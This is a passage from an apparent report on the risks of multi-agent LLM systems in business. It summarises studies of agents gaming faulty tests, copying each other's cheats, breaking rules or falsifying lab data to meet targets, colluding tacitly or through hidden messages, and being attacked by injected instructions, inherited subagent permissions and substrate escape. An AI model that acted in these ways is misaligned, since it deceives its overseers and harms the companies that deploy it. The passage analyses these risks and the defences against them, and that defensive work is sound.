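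The result is worrying for companies under either explanation. If the wording made the difference, the first agent helped the attacker by removing the warning signs. An intake agent could do the same by rewriting a strange note on a receipt as a normal-looking payment request.

The attack's success also depended on the receiving agent's tools. When the researchers gave three of the models a tool that could only test a network connection, the attack through another agent failed on all three, because the receiving agent picked out the network address and ignored the rest of the request. The attack succeeded again with a more flexible tool that could start other programs. A payment tool that accepts only a claim number would let an attacker control much less than one that accepts free text.

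The models in this experiment are now old, and newer ones are better at rejecting false claims of authority. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) tested 15 models on 50 prompts that made such claims, with ten attempts at each. Twelve models never carried out the requested action. GPT-4.1-mini carried it out in 24% of trials, and for some prompts it complied every time.

Agents can refuse a suspicious claim more easily than a request that looks routine. In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted most harmful instructions in legal documents when the harm was obvious, but far fewer when the instruction looked like an ordinary step, such as copying another person into an email because the client's agreement supposedly required it. Requests between business agents nearly always look like ordinary steps, so the progress in resisting false claims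 of authority may not help much there.

### What a new agent inherits

Some agents can create others to handle part of a task. The new agent, or subagent, needs instructions and permissions, and the simplest design is to copy them from its parent. *When Child Inherits* (Cai, Zhang and Hei, 2026) examines this design in OpenClaw, a popular open-source personal agent. An OpenClaw subagent can receive its parent's full conversation history and login credentials. By default, it can also use almost all tools, except those for managing conversations.

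The researchers showed the effect with a harmless rule, telling the main agent to read out a certain file whenever a message contained the word "popcorn". They then had it create a subagent to tell jokes about history, without mentioning the rule. The subagent read out the file when a message to it contained the word. A malicious instruction in the main agent's memory could reach every later subagent in the same way.

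In another test, a subagent with an unrelated task followed instructions to run a disguised program and set it to start at every login. OpenClaw did not block this, although the researchers had enabled command-line access, which goes beyond the default settings. Another subagent, which reported the price of Bitcoin every half hour, obeyed a request to shut down a price-tracking subagent that it had not created. An attacker could use the same weakness to shut down an agent that looks for fraud.

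Inherited permissions can undo a careful division of work between agents. For example, the approval agent might create a subagent to read a long hotel bill. If the subagent inherits all of the approval agent's permissions, it can approve claims while it reads an untrusted document.

Cai and colleagues propose that a parent agent may not grant a subagent any permission that the parent doesn't hold. This prevents a subagent from gaining new powers but wouldn't help with the hotel bill, because the approval agent does hold the power to approve. Their proposed registry therefore also restricts each subagent to the tools that its role requires, so a subagent that reads bills would have no power to approve. The researchers explain how the registry would block their attacks but report no tests of it.

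A subagent can also keep working on a task after the reason for it is gone. OpenClaw gives a subagent a copy of its parent's memory, and later corrections to the original don't reach the copy. If the approval agent discovers that a claim is fraudulent, a subagent it created earlier may continue to process the claim. Reid and colleagues describe a similar failure in which a supervisor agent stops but the agents working for it carry on. Tran-Truong and colleagues tested five cases in which an agent tried to finish a cancelled task. A fixed list of allowed destinations let all five attempts through because their destinations were still on the list, while *DelegateGuard* blocked them all.

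The OpenClaw tests are demonstrations without success rates, so they can't show how often such attacks would work. All the attacks also worked with models from five other companies, which supports the researchers' view that the weakness lies mainly in the framework. Two other open-source frameworks, Agent Zero and Hermes, give subagents a prompt for their role instead of the parent's full memory, which provides some protection. Cai and colleagues attribute this design to a smaller range of features rather than deliberate security, so the protection could disappear as the frameworks add features.

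### What a signed token proves

In the four-agent example, the payment agent relied on a status in the claim record. A company could instead require a signed token, a small digital record whose signature ordinary code can check. A token might authorise one payment of €1,200 for expense claim 2071 to the claimant's registered account before six o'clock.

Before the payment goes out, the code checks the token's signature and compares every detail in the token with the requested payment. If the intake agent only writes "approved" in the notes, there is no token and the payment fails. Changing the amount to €4,200 would invalidate the signature. A second attempt with the same token would also fail, because the code keeps a list of used tokens. The token therefore shows who authorised the payment and for which claim.

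These details matter because many access tokens are much less specific. Surapani and colleagues note that permissions in OAuth, the standard behind much of today's online access, may let a program read files without specifying why, which files or how many times. Such a token may also remain valid after the task ends. Some newer types, such as macaroons, let each holder add restrictions but not remove them. For example, a supervisor agent could add "only claim 2071" to a macaroon before passing it on.

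A signature proves that the approval agent authorised the payment, but it doesn't show that the request was honest or that the agent had a good reason to authorise it. If the agent accepts the false statement about the manager and issues a token, both the token and the payment order are valid. Binding the token to a claim prevents someone from using it for a different claim, but the original claim may still be false.

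The signing key is another weakness, because an attacker who steals it can issue tokens for any claim. With some types of signature, the same secret key both creates and checks tokens, so every agent that can check a token can also forge one. Public-key signatures avoid this by using separate keys for signing and checking. Dantuluri and Sundi tied each token to the agent that received it, so an attacker who stole a token could use it only by also impersonating that agent. Proving an agent's identity is harder when the agents belong to different companies.

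### Tokens and policy checks under attack

*Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (Safin, Zisad and colleagues, 2026) tests what tokens add to a separate policy check. The test used a chain of four agents. A supervisor assigns the task, a researcher gathers information, a validator approves or rejects the proposed action, and an executor carries it out. The supervisor is ordinary code, and the researcher and validator both use the model Gemma 4 31B.

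The agents worked on a copy of 1,000 email records in a sandbox, an isolated environment where their actions had real effects but could do no harm outside it. The researchers could therefore count actual changes to the data instead of relying on what the agents reported. They used 60 tasks, 36 legitimate and 24 unsafe, and ran the main tests three times.

Two checks protected the executor. The first required a signed token valid for one task and one use. The second, a policy check outside the model, compared the proposed action and the data it would affect with a written list of what the system allowed. The policy check never read the researcher's documents or the validator's reasons, so malicious text in them couldn't influence it.

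In the first attack, the researchers replaced the validator with a program that forged approvals. The executor carried out every unsafe action without the checks and none with both checks in place, although the validator still approved everything. Because the researchers compromised the validator themselves, the test measures only whether the later checks block unsafe actions.

The researchers then removed the checks one at a time, against an attacker who had the signing key. The token alone gave no protection, since the attacker could sign every forged approval, but the policy check alone blocked every unsafe action. The researchers conclude that "a signature authorizes provenance, not permission". They didn't test an attacker without the key, against whom the token should be more useful.

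The policy check had a perfect score in the main tests, but it used the same labels that the researchers used to grade the results, so it could hardly fail. They repeated the attacks with a handwritten policy that had no access to the labels and again found no unsafe actions, but the same team wrote both the policy and the tasks. A real company's rules are likely to have gaps. In the expense system, a policy check could confirm that the amount matches the claim and the money goes to the employee's registered account. It could also look for the manager's agreement in a system that the agents can't edit, which would have stopped the false advance, but a well-forged receipt would still pass all these checks.

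*Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (2026) supports enforcing permissions in ordinary code. Models differed in how often they requested an action with invalid proof of authorisation, but a tool designed to refuse such requests blocked every one.

Safin and colleagues' second attack hid a forged approval in a document that the researcher agent retrieved. The attack never led to an unsafe action, even without the checks, because the validator flagged the claim as suspicious. But the validator also flagged legitimate tasks, and with both checks active it blocked 53 of 108 legitimate attempts. The researchers then added another agent to remove false claims of approval before they reached the validator, and the number of blocked legitimate attempts fell to eight. They warn that their forged approval was conspicuous, so a subtler one might get past both agents. The results also come from only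 one model and one arrangement of agents.

The blocked tasks suggest that someone who can't get a false claim paid might still stop honest ones by planting a suspicious approval in a document that the agents consult for every claim. Tokens and policy checks only block payments, so they can't overrule an agent that refuses to approve an honest claim.

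## Agents that copy cheating or collude

Agents can also break a company's rules when nobody is attacking them. One agent may copy a shortcut from another agent's finished work, or two agents may settle into a pattern that meets both their targets but harms the company. These cases involve no hidden instructions or forged approvals, so filters for injected text and checks on signed tokens would not catch them.

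### Copied cheating, tacit coordination and secret collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) defines AI collusion as unwanted cooperation between AI systems. In ordinary use, collusion means secretive cooperation at someone else's expense. It is explicit if the parties communicate and tacit if they don't. Two petrol stations that agree on a price by phone collude explicitly. If each has only learned that the other follows its price rises, their coordination is tacit.

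Most research on collusion concerns competitors, but agents inside one company usually have a common purpose. Hammond and colleagues' definition of collusion covers them too, because agents with the same interests can still cooperate in ways nobody wanted. For example, an approval agent and a payment agent could both rush claims through because doing so earns them good scores.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, 2025) describes how agents could hide collusion from whoever monitors them by using steganography, which conceals a message inside ordinary-looking text. In an experiment that Hammond and colleagues summarise, GPT-4 sent hidden messages without detection 26% of the time, compared with 18% for the weaker GPT-3.5. Both models are now old, but it is worrying that the more capable one did better.

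Agents can copy cheating without cooperating. One agent sees that a shortcut worked for another and uses it too, and neither has to benefit from the other's cheating. This fits what Schroeder de Witt calls multi-agent emergence, in which harmful behaviour arises from the agents' interaction without outside infiltration. A monitor that searches agents' messages for signs of a conspiracy would miss copied cheating, because the agents may only have read the same file.

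### Cheating on a faulty test

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) is the largest study of copied cheating. It consists of 17 experiments, and Vaid set the predictions and analysis for each one in advance. The experiments used six commercial models and about 20,000 agents, counting an agent again for every round it worked. About 80% of that total comes from one model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

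Reward hacking means passing by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded. Each agent received a programming problem and a set of tests, one of which expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed that test. The instructions forbade changing the tests or writing code that treated the test inputs as special cases. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or stop and report the problem. An agent cheated if it broke these rules to pass the faulty test, for example by writing a program that returned the wrong answer for that one input.

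Agents in teams could open a shared record of their teammates' submissions from the previous round. An automatic check labelled code that passed the tests as accepted and all other code as rejected. The table shows results for GPT-5.6 Luna from several of the experiments.

| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only the task | 7% |
| The team instructions and an empty record | 33% |
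| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 34% |

The first two rows differ because of one sentence in the team instructions, which accurately told agents that code passing the visible tests is accepted. This sentence was enough to produce the first cheats. When Vaid gave it to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 in teams with an empty record and no such sentence.

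The contrast between 94% and 4% probably exaggerates the effect of seeing a cheat, because these agents worked in live teams, where accepted cheats were more likely to appear on problems that invited cheating. A cleaner experiment kept the problems the same and planted the records. Adding one accepted cheat raised cheating from 44% to 96% with GPT-5.6 Luna, from 9% to 86% with GPT-4.1, and from 17% to 58% with GPT-5.6 Terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

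Only part of this risk is specific to multi-agent systems. When Vaid presented an accepted cheat as the agent's own earlier attempt, 72 of 84 agents repeated it, compared with 84 of 84 when it appeared to come from a teammate. A single agent with long-term memory could therefore pick up the same habit from its own past work, but in a team, one agent's cheat can also reach all the others.

### Why rejecting a cheat is not enough

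Most agents copied a cheat even when the record labelled it rejected. Vaid also replaced the automatic check with an AI reviewer that read the code. The reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw the result went on to cheat.

Agents may copy cheats for two reasons. They may take an accepted cheat as a sign that cheating is allowed, which would explain why they copied accepted cheats more often than rejected ones. A cheat also shows them working code that passes a test no honest solution can pass. Rejected cheats still show this code, so removing them from the record might reduce copying, but Vaid did not test this.

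Warnings from honest agents worked best before the automatic check had accepted a cheat. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, compared with 82% when it was labelled as accepted.

Cheating could also carry over to new work. Vaid gave agents a second problem in the same conversation, this time with an empty record. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem, 70% cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those whose first record had also been empty. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated. Starting a new agent for each expense claim would probably remove most of the effect, as long as the new agent doesn't read the old record.

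### How far cheating spreads

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. On one problem, the share of cheating agents rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. On a second problem, however, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so how far cheating spreads depends heavily on the task.

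It also depends on how often honest work succeeds, according to Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*. Suppose each agent sees k examples of work that passed a check, and a small share x of all passing work is cheating. The agent then sees exactly one cheat with a probability of about kx. If it copies that cheat with probability θ, each attempt adds about kθx new cheats. Honest work passes at a rate u and dilutes them, so the share of cheating in the next round is approximately

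(kθ/u) × x

Cheating spreads if kθ/u is above 1, where k is the number of examples, θ is the chance of copying and u is the share of honest work that passes. With five examples and a 10% chance of copying, the factor is about 0.6 when honest work passes 80% of the time, so cheating dies out. If honest work passes only 40% of the time, the factor rises to 1.25 and cheating grows. A target that honest agents seldom meet makes cheating more tempting and also leaves fewer honest successes to copy.

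Hu and colleagues trained small models to cheat on coding tests and gave their work to 14 other models as examples. After seeing ten examples from one of these small models, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 85% of its submissions and GPT-5.5 in fewer than 1%. But after a failed first attempt and an error report, GPT-5.5 cheated in about 25% of cases. The ranking is roughly the reverse of Vaid's, where the OpenAI models copied and Claude Opus 5.5 did not, so a model's maker is again a poor guide to whether it will copy.

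A supervisor agent that doesn't cheat can still make the problem worse. In Hu and colleagues' tests, several supervisors that chose agents partly by past results gave more work to the cheating agent than to an honest version of the same model.

### Targets that reward misconduct

A badly chosen performance target can create the same kind of pressure as a faulty test. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tested single agents in 40 simulated workplaces where a target conflicted with the rules. In one scenario, an agent had to invite at least 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 of the 55 in the database qualified. An agent running on MiniMax M2.7 overwrote the laboratory results of the other 25 and described this as correcting the data.

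Among the 12 models, the share of runs with deliberate violations ranged from zero for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20. Most models also broke rules when the instructions presented the target only as an incentive, not as an order. The models seldom broke rules out of ignorance. When Li and colleagues later asked Grok 4.20 to judge its own 49 violations, it rated 46 as unethical. Reminding an agent of a rule may therefore achieve little if breaking it still helps the agent meet its target.

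*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested a situation much closer to the production system. Twelve models acted as a company's purchasing agent, with a rule that purchases over $1,000 must come from suppliers with an environmental certificate. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800. When the rule was a plain requirement, most models always obeyed it. When the instructions added that breaking it carried a small risk of a $2,400 fine, Gemini 3 Flash's compliance fell from 100% to 34%. The model seems to have treated the fine as a cost to weigh against the saving, which was also $2,400 and, unlike the fine, was certain.

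Across all these conditions, compliance ranged from 43.5% to 89.5% depending on the model. Pressure from managers and news about other agents, such as one that had escaped an audit, also caused large failures. The agent mentioned the rule in its stated reasoning in 96% of violations, so a company that reads its agents' logs should be able to find most of the violations.

### A written ban in a simulated market

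Companies often respond to misconduct by writing a rule against it. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, tested whether such a rule stops tacit collusion between two agents, each running a firm that can make products A and B. A costs the first firm $40 a unit to make and B costs $50, and the second firm's costs are reversed. Each round, the agents choose how much of each product to make. They see past prices, quantities and profits but exchange no messages.

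*Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), which this experiment replicates, sets the price of each product at $100 minus half the total quantity of that product. Under this rule, if each firm chooses its best response to the other, it makes about 47 units of its cheaper product and 27 of the other product. Each product then sells for about $63, and each firm earns $1,444. If the firms divide the market and each makes only 60 units of its cheaper product, the price rises to $70 and each firm earns $1,800. Either firm could earn another $200 in the short run by also making 20 units of its rival's product, so the division lasts only if neither does this.

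Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared three conditions: no rule, a written ban on collusion and market division, and a program that monitored the market and fined or suspended firms. They tested GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash in same-model and mixed pairs, with 90 runs per condition. The collusion score, from 0 to 4, measures how far the firms specialise in and dominate individual products beyond the competitive level.

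| | No rule | Written ban | Monitoring and fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

They conclude that "declarative prohibitions do not bind under optimisation pressure". The logic is simple. Fines deter collusion if

pS ≥ Δπ

where p is the chance of detection and penalty, S the size of the penalty and Δπ the extra profit from colluding. In the worked example Δπ is $356, so with a 50% chance of detection the penalty must be at least $711. A ban that nobody enforces has a penalty of zero.

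The conclusion is a little too strong for the data. The ban lowered Grok-4 Fast's average score from 3.20 to 2.40 but raised GPT-5 Mini's from 2.93 to 3.60, so its effect depends on the model. It also conflicted with an instruction to maximise long-run profit, and the ban's own text included an instruction to maximise the firm's profit. The success of the fines also calls for some caution. The program penalised specialisation and market concentration, which the collusion score also measures, so the agents may have learned to look less collusive by that measure.

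*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) recommends mixing models from different makers to make collusion harder. Mixing did not help much in the simulated market, where mixed pairs scored about the same as pairs using the same model.

### Approval agents judged on speed

Suppose a company runs ten copies of the approval agent and scores each on the share of claims it closes within two minutes. One copy stops comparing claims with the employee's earlier ones and closes each claim in thirty seconds. If the copies share a log of closed claims, the others can see how it handled each one and that the claim met the target. A supervisor that assigns claims by speed would also send the fast copy more work.

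As in Vaid's experiments, the agents here have a clear rule, a score that doesn't measure whether they follow it, and a shared record of the shortcut and its success. But most expense claims are genuine and simple, so an honest agent can usually meet the target, whereas nobody could honestly pass Vaid's faulty test. A log of decisions may also not show that a copy skipped a check, which would make the omission hard for other agents to imitate.

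Approval agents can also escalate a difficult claim to a person, much as Vaid's agents could report the faulty test. Escalating works only if the company doesn't count an escalated claim as a missed target. In a system with just one agent of each type, there is less to copy, because no other agent does the same job.

### Planning agents that share a misleading measure

Companies often measure production by the share of planned units that the factory makes. Suppose a company judges both its demand agent and its planning agent by this measure, and customers want 1,000 units but the factory can make only 800. An accurate forecast leads to a plan for 1,000 units and a score of 80%. If the demand agent lowers its forecast to 800, the planning agent schedules 800, the factory makes them all and both agents score 100%, but customers still wait for 200 units. This error persists because it improves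 the agents' scores, unlike an error from an accidental feedback loop.

The agents can do this without messaging each other, as long as they have a record of which forecasts led to good scores. In one respect this is easier than collusion in the simulated market, where each firm could gain $200 by breaking the pattern. A demand agent that returned to the honest forecast would lower both its own score and the planning agent's. But firms in the market saw their profits after every round, while a planning agent may never see its score.

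The company might supply this feedback itself by repeatedly rewriting the agents' instructions and keeping the versions that score best. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) found that this kind of optimisation led competing agents to more stable tacit collusion than learning from past rounds alone, even when nobody mentioned collusion in the instructions.

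Secret collusion is a less likely problem in either workflow. In *COLOSSEUM*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave some agents in cooperative teams a private channel and measured how far the team's results fell below those of normal cooperation. Most of the 19 models colluded to some extent without being told to. However, agents often planned collusion in their messages but then acted normally. Companies should therefore check what agents do as well as what they write to each other.

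### Whether laboratory incentives exaggerate the problem

These experiments make misconduct unusually rewarding. Vaid's agents couldn't pass every test without cheating, and Okamoto and colleagues' certified suppliers were slower, worse and nearly twice as expensive. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most experiments. Li and colleagues describe their benchmark as a stress test that can't estimate how often agents misbehave in real use.

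The objection is convincing about the percentages, since a company has no reason to expect 94% of its approval agents to copy a shortcut. Collusion also weakens under more realistic conditions. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, found that identical pricing agents kept prices 22% above the competitive level, while agents that differed in patience kept them 10% above it and agents with unequal access to data kept them 7% above it. Adding competitors also broke up the collusion.

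But artificial incentives don't explain all the cheating. In Vaid's live teams, a third of agents cheated in the first round, before anyone had planted anything, and the instructions offered no reward beyond acceptance. Okamoto and colleagues placed their agents in an ordinary-looking workplace chat to make the models less likely to recognise a test, and a manager's request to save money still led to violations. Companies can also set impossible targets by accident. For example, a two-minute limit may be enough for a taxi receipt but not for a trip with forty receipts in three currencies.

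The strongest real-world evidence comes from German petrol stations, many of which began using adaptive pricing software in 2017. According to a study that Hammond and colleagues cite, adoption raised profit margins by 28% in markets with two stations, which suggests that the programs learned to avoid competing. These programs were much simpler than today's agents and were used by rival businesses, but they set prices for real customers under ordinary commercial incentives.

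## Workflows that include other companies' agents

The expense and production systems described so far each belong to one company, which controls every agent in them. But a travel provider's agent could send hotel invoices directly to the intake agent, and a supplier's agent could negotiate quantities and delivery dates with the purchasing agent.

Unlike a forged receipt, another company's agent can respond to the intake agent. If the intake agent rejects an invoice because the booking number is missing, the travel provider's agent can send a corrected one. This saves time when the invoice is genuine, but a compromised agent could use the intake agent's replies to find out which details it checks. The company receiving the invoice can't inspect the other agent's instructions, model or permissions, or switch that agent off.

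In purchasing, links between different companies' agents still seem to be rare. According to Reid and colleagues, agents from the company Pactum already negotiate with suppliers on behalf of Walmart, within set limits, but people still negotiate for the suppliers. The researchers expect agents to start negotiating with each other soon.

### Three tiers of governance

Reid and colleagues' framework for the Australian government sorts multi-agent systems by the minimum set of rules that binds any two interacting agents.

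| Tier | Who sets the rules | Basis for trust | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organisation | It deployed every agent itself | The four-agent expense system |
| Federated governance | The participants jointly, or a platform such as a marketplace | A shared agreement and shared technical systems | A purchasing agent and a supplier's agent under a standing contract |
| Open environments | No central authority | None, unless the agents can verify each other | A purchasing agent that asks unknown suppliers for quotations |

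The tier determines who can fix a problem. In the first tier, the company can change or stop any agent. In the second, each company controls only its own agents, and anything beyond that depends on what the companies have agreed. Reid and colleagues compare the second tier to a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which involves two national regulators and two air traffic control systems but is routine because both countries follow a common framework.

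A company can leave the first tier without noticing. Reid and colleagues warn about systems built to deal with human suppliers or customers. If a supplier starts using an agent to answer emails, the company's purchasing agent becomes part of a larger multi-agent system, even though the company has changed nothing. This is in tension with their statement that a company enters a tier through its own deployment decisions.

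### Failures when companies share rules

Ambiguous terms cause trouble even between agents of one company, and a common message format doesn't make their meaning clear. If two companies' agents agree on "delivery: 1 October", the supplier may mean the day the goods leave its warehouse and the buyer the day they arrive, unless the companies share a definition of "delivery".

The companies also have different interests. Reid and colleagues describe bargaining tactics that an agent can develop during a negotiation without instructions from its owner. A supplier's agent might falsely claim that another customer wants the last batch. It might honour several small deals to build trust and then break a large one. It could also exploit a flaw in the purchasing agent. If that agent accepts any offer 10% below the first quotation, the supplier's agent can ask €12 for a part worth €10 and settle at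 €10.80. The evidence that agents bargain in bad faith comes from simulations, so it's unclear how often they would do so in real negotiations.

An outside agent may also draw a company's agent away from the agreed channels, for example by sending a link to a different messaging service. Reid and colleagues call this substrate escape. In a demonstration by the security company Zenity Labs, an injected instruction made an agent set up a new chat connection, and the agent then accepted messages through it from an attacker's Telegram bot. Such an agent is effectively in the third tier, where the contract's protections no longer apply.

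The table lists the main failures and some of the controls that Reid and colleagues propose. The first four rows cover how the agents interact, and the rest cover governance.

| Failure | Each company alone | The agreement | Shared technical systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misunderstood messages | Structured messages and requests for clarification | Common definitions and a dispute procedure | One enforced message format |
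| Spread of malicious instructions | Filters on incoming text and fewer permissions | Joint attack tests | Monitored channels and labels that record where text came from |
| Deceptive bargaining | Human approval of large or irreversible deals | Standards of conduct and cancellation periods | Records of each agent's past conduct |
| Substrate escape | A list of permitted services | | |
| Unauthorised deals | Human review of important commitments | Common definitions of terms such as "place order" | Confirmation by both agents and a cooling-off period |
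| Data passed on without permission | Separate context for each outside agent and filters on outgoing text | A map of data flows and a joint response plan | |
| Broken chain of records | | | Shared identities and signed, tamper-evident logs |
| Patterns that no company can see alone | | Shared incident reports | Monitoring across all agents |
| No test of the whole system | Tests against simulated outside agents | Compulsory joint tests | A shared test environment |

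The framework also covers agents that collude on prices, exhaust a shared resource or destabilise a market. These risks matter more in a marketplace with many buyers and sellers than between one company and its supplier.

A company can limit its own spending and filter what its agents disclose without anyone's help, but it needs the other company's cooperation to reconstruct a disputed deal, because that company holds half the records. A small manufacturer has little power to make a large travel provider join a test or share its logs. It would also have to negotiate with every supplier separately, unless they all trade through a marketplace that sets common terms.

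### Open environments

Reid and colleagues advise that, without a common framework, companies should assume any outside agent may be hostile. A company can restrict its own agent in response, for example by letting its purchasing agent collect quotations from unknown suppliers but not accept them.

Alternatively, the agent can deal only with others that follow the same voluntary standards, using public registers to check their identities and reputations. These registers are still immature, and a dishonest supplier could create 20 identities that all recommend one another. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers traced more than 1.5 million agents to about 17,000 people. One person may have good reasons to run many agents, but a purchasing agent that counted recommendations there could easily treat several from the same person as independent.

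### How agents find each other and reach tools

Two open protocols handle much of the technical side. Agent2Agent (A2A) lets one agent delegate work to another, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to tools and data. The purchasing agent could use A2A to negotiate with a supplier's agent and MCP to look up stock levels in the ERP system.

Google published A2A in April 2025. Version 1.0, the first stable version, followed in March 2026, and Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, describes how it works. A first contact between the purchasing agent and a supplier's agent might go as follows:

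1. The supplier publishes an Agent Card, a file at a fixed address on its website. The card lists the agent's skills, the address for requests and the accepted login methods.
2. The purchasing agent's software fetches the card, checks any signature on it and chooses a connection type that both agents support.
3. The purchasing agent logs in and sends a task, such as a request for 500 brackets by 1 October.
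4. The supplier's agent reports the status of the task until it finishes. If it needs a credential or a person's approval, it pauses the task and explains why.

Throughout this exchange, the purchasing agent has no access to the other agent's model, memory, tools or plans. A2A's documentation presents this as a strength, because companies can then protect a remote agent with the same security standards as any other web application.

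More than 150 organisations support the A2A protocol, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026), which announced the project's move to that foundation in August. The announcement also mentions production use in supply chains, but the uses it describes in detail are phone assistants, cloud platforms and online shopping, so it offers little evidence about negotiations between manufacturers and suppliers.

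### What the protocols secure

A valid signature on an Agent Card shows that nobody has changed the card since it was signed. The Agentic AI Foundation overstates this protection when it describes signed cards as a form of identity verification, because, as Ghumare points out, the company must still decide whether it trusts the organisation behind the signing key. An attacker could copy a real supplier's card, replace the address for requests and sign the copy with a new key. The signature would be valid, so the purchasing company needs to get the supplier's real key from a separate source, such as the contract.

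Signatures don't make a card's content safe either, because the descriptions on the card enter the purchasing agent's input, where they could act as a prompt injection. Lane (2026) built a directory of these cards and reports in *Most Published Agent Cards Are Not Actually A2A* that most of them don't even follow the protocol's format.

Under A2A's rules, pausing a task doesn't authorise anything by itself, and a credential that an agent obtains for one step doesn't automatically cover later messages. Agents should also receive credentials through a separate channel, because otherwise every agent in a chain of delegation could read them.

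The latest revision of MCP was released on 28 July 2026 (Anthropic, *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude*, 2026). It requires each server to accept only access tokens issued specifically for that server (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Suppose the purchasing agent uses a token to search a supplier's catalogue. If the supplier tries the same token on the company's accounts server, that server must refuse it.

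*The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (Dissanayaka, 2026) presents the July revision as a decisive security improvement that draws on earlier confused deputy failures. However, part of the protection predates the revision, as *The MCP Security Implementation Playbook* notes that the software requesting access has had to bind each token to a single server since June 2025. The July revision added, among other changes, a check on which service issued the authorisation.

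None of this helps if a server doesn't require authorisation. The previous specification, Model Context Protocol (2025), made authorisation optional, so a company should check whether each outside server uses it.

### What they leave to the companies

A2A has no standard registry of agents, and it describes their skills only through names, labels and examples. If two suppliers both advertise "express delivery", the protocol doesn't define how fast that is. It also leaves payment to other systems, such as the Agent Payments Protocol that Google Cloud and PayPal are developing.

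The companies also have to decide what an authenticated agent may do. A successful login, like a signed token, identifies the sender but doesn't show that the message is true or that the supplier has allowed its agent to promise a discount.

### Why neither company sees the whole exchange

When something goes wrong, each company has only part of the evidence. *Seven Security Challenges That Must be Solved in Cross-domain Multi-agent LLM Systems* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) attributes this partly to separate logs. Each company has its own rules on what to record and how long to keep it, and legal or privacy rules may prevent it from sharing everything. For example, the supplier's log might show a request for 5,000 brackets but not the forecast behind it. The buyer's log would show the promised delivery date but not whether the supplier had the capacity to meet it.

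Language models make the problem worse because they mix all their inputs as they process them. Ordinary software can label a piece of data and keep the label through every step, but Ko and colleagues argue that such labels don't survive this mixing. If the purchasing agent buys too much steel after reading a supplier's warning, a price list and last month's orders, nobody can be sure which text caused the decision.

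Reid and colleagues nevertheless recommend labelling data by origin. The two positions are compatible if code outside the model adds the labels. The code could mark everything the purchasing agent writes after reading a supplier's message as possibly influenced by that supplier. An investigator could then trust that unlabelled work was free of the supplier's influence, but most of the agent's work would soon carry the label, so it would be little help in explaining any one decision.

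Signed logs are more practical. Each company signs the record of its own agents' actions, and a shared identity system lets investigators match the records. A signature shows that a company stands by its record, but it doesn't prove the recorded actions took place. The logs also need compatible identities and formats, which is difficult when companies buy their agents from different vendors.

### A production plan inferred from two answers

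Answers that look harmless separately can reveal a secret when combined, even if they come from different agents. In an example from Ko and colleagues, an outside contractor asks a company's payroll agent for the highest salary in a department and its personnel agent for the name of the best-paid employee. Together, the answers give the contractor that person's exact salary.

A supplier could work out a production plan in a similar way. Suppose a company makes a standard pump with eight screws and is preparing a new pump with twelve. Each has one motor. The company's agents may discuss deliveries with suppliers but must not reveal how many pumps of each model it plans to make.

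The purchasing agent orders 1,000 motors for week 40. The motor supplier's agent then asks the logistics agent how many screws will arrive that week, supposedly to avoid a queue at the loading bay, and gets the answer 9,200. If the company makes x standard pumps and y new ones, then

x + y = 1,000

8x + 12y = 9,200

so x is 700 and y is 300. If the figures for week 39 were 1,000 motors and 8,000 screws, the supplier can also infer that production of the new pump starts in week 40.

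The calculation works only if the supplier knows how many screws each pump needs and the company uses parts in the week they arrive. Larger stocks would make the result less certain. Rounding is a weaker defence. If the logistics agent rounds the number of screws to the nearest thousand, it reports 9,000, and the supplier can still infer that the company plans between 125 and 375 new pumps, which reveals the launch.

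Access controls on the production schedule wouldn't prevent this, because the supplier never opens it. A filter that checks each answer separately would approve both answers. A single agent handling both conversations would at least have both figures, although it might not notice what they reveal together.

Ko and colleagues suggest a "semantic firewall", a separate model that reads all the conversations together and blocks an answer that, combined with earlier ones, would let someone infer something they aren't allowed to know. It could help here because both answers come from the company's own agents. But if the motor supplier gets the number of screws from the screw supplier, the firewall has no access to that conversation, and the company depends on confidentiality clauses in its contracts.

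Ko and colleagues propose the firewall but report no experiments on it. They also call for a pause in large-scale deployment until researchers have solved all seven of their challenges. That seems too strong for cases like this one, since a company can already keep outside agents away from its logistics agent.

### Who pays for a wrong order

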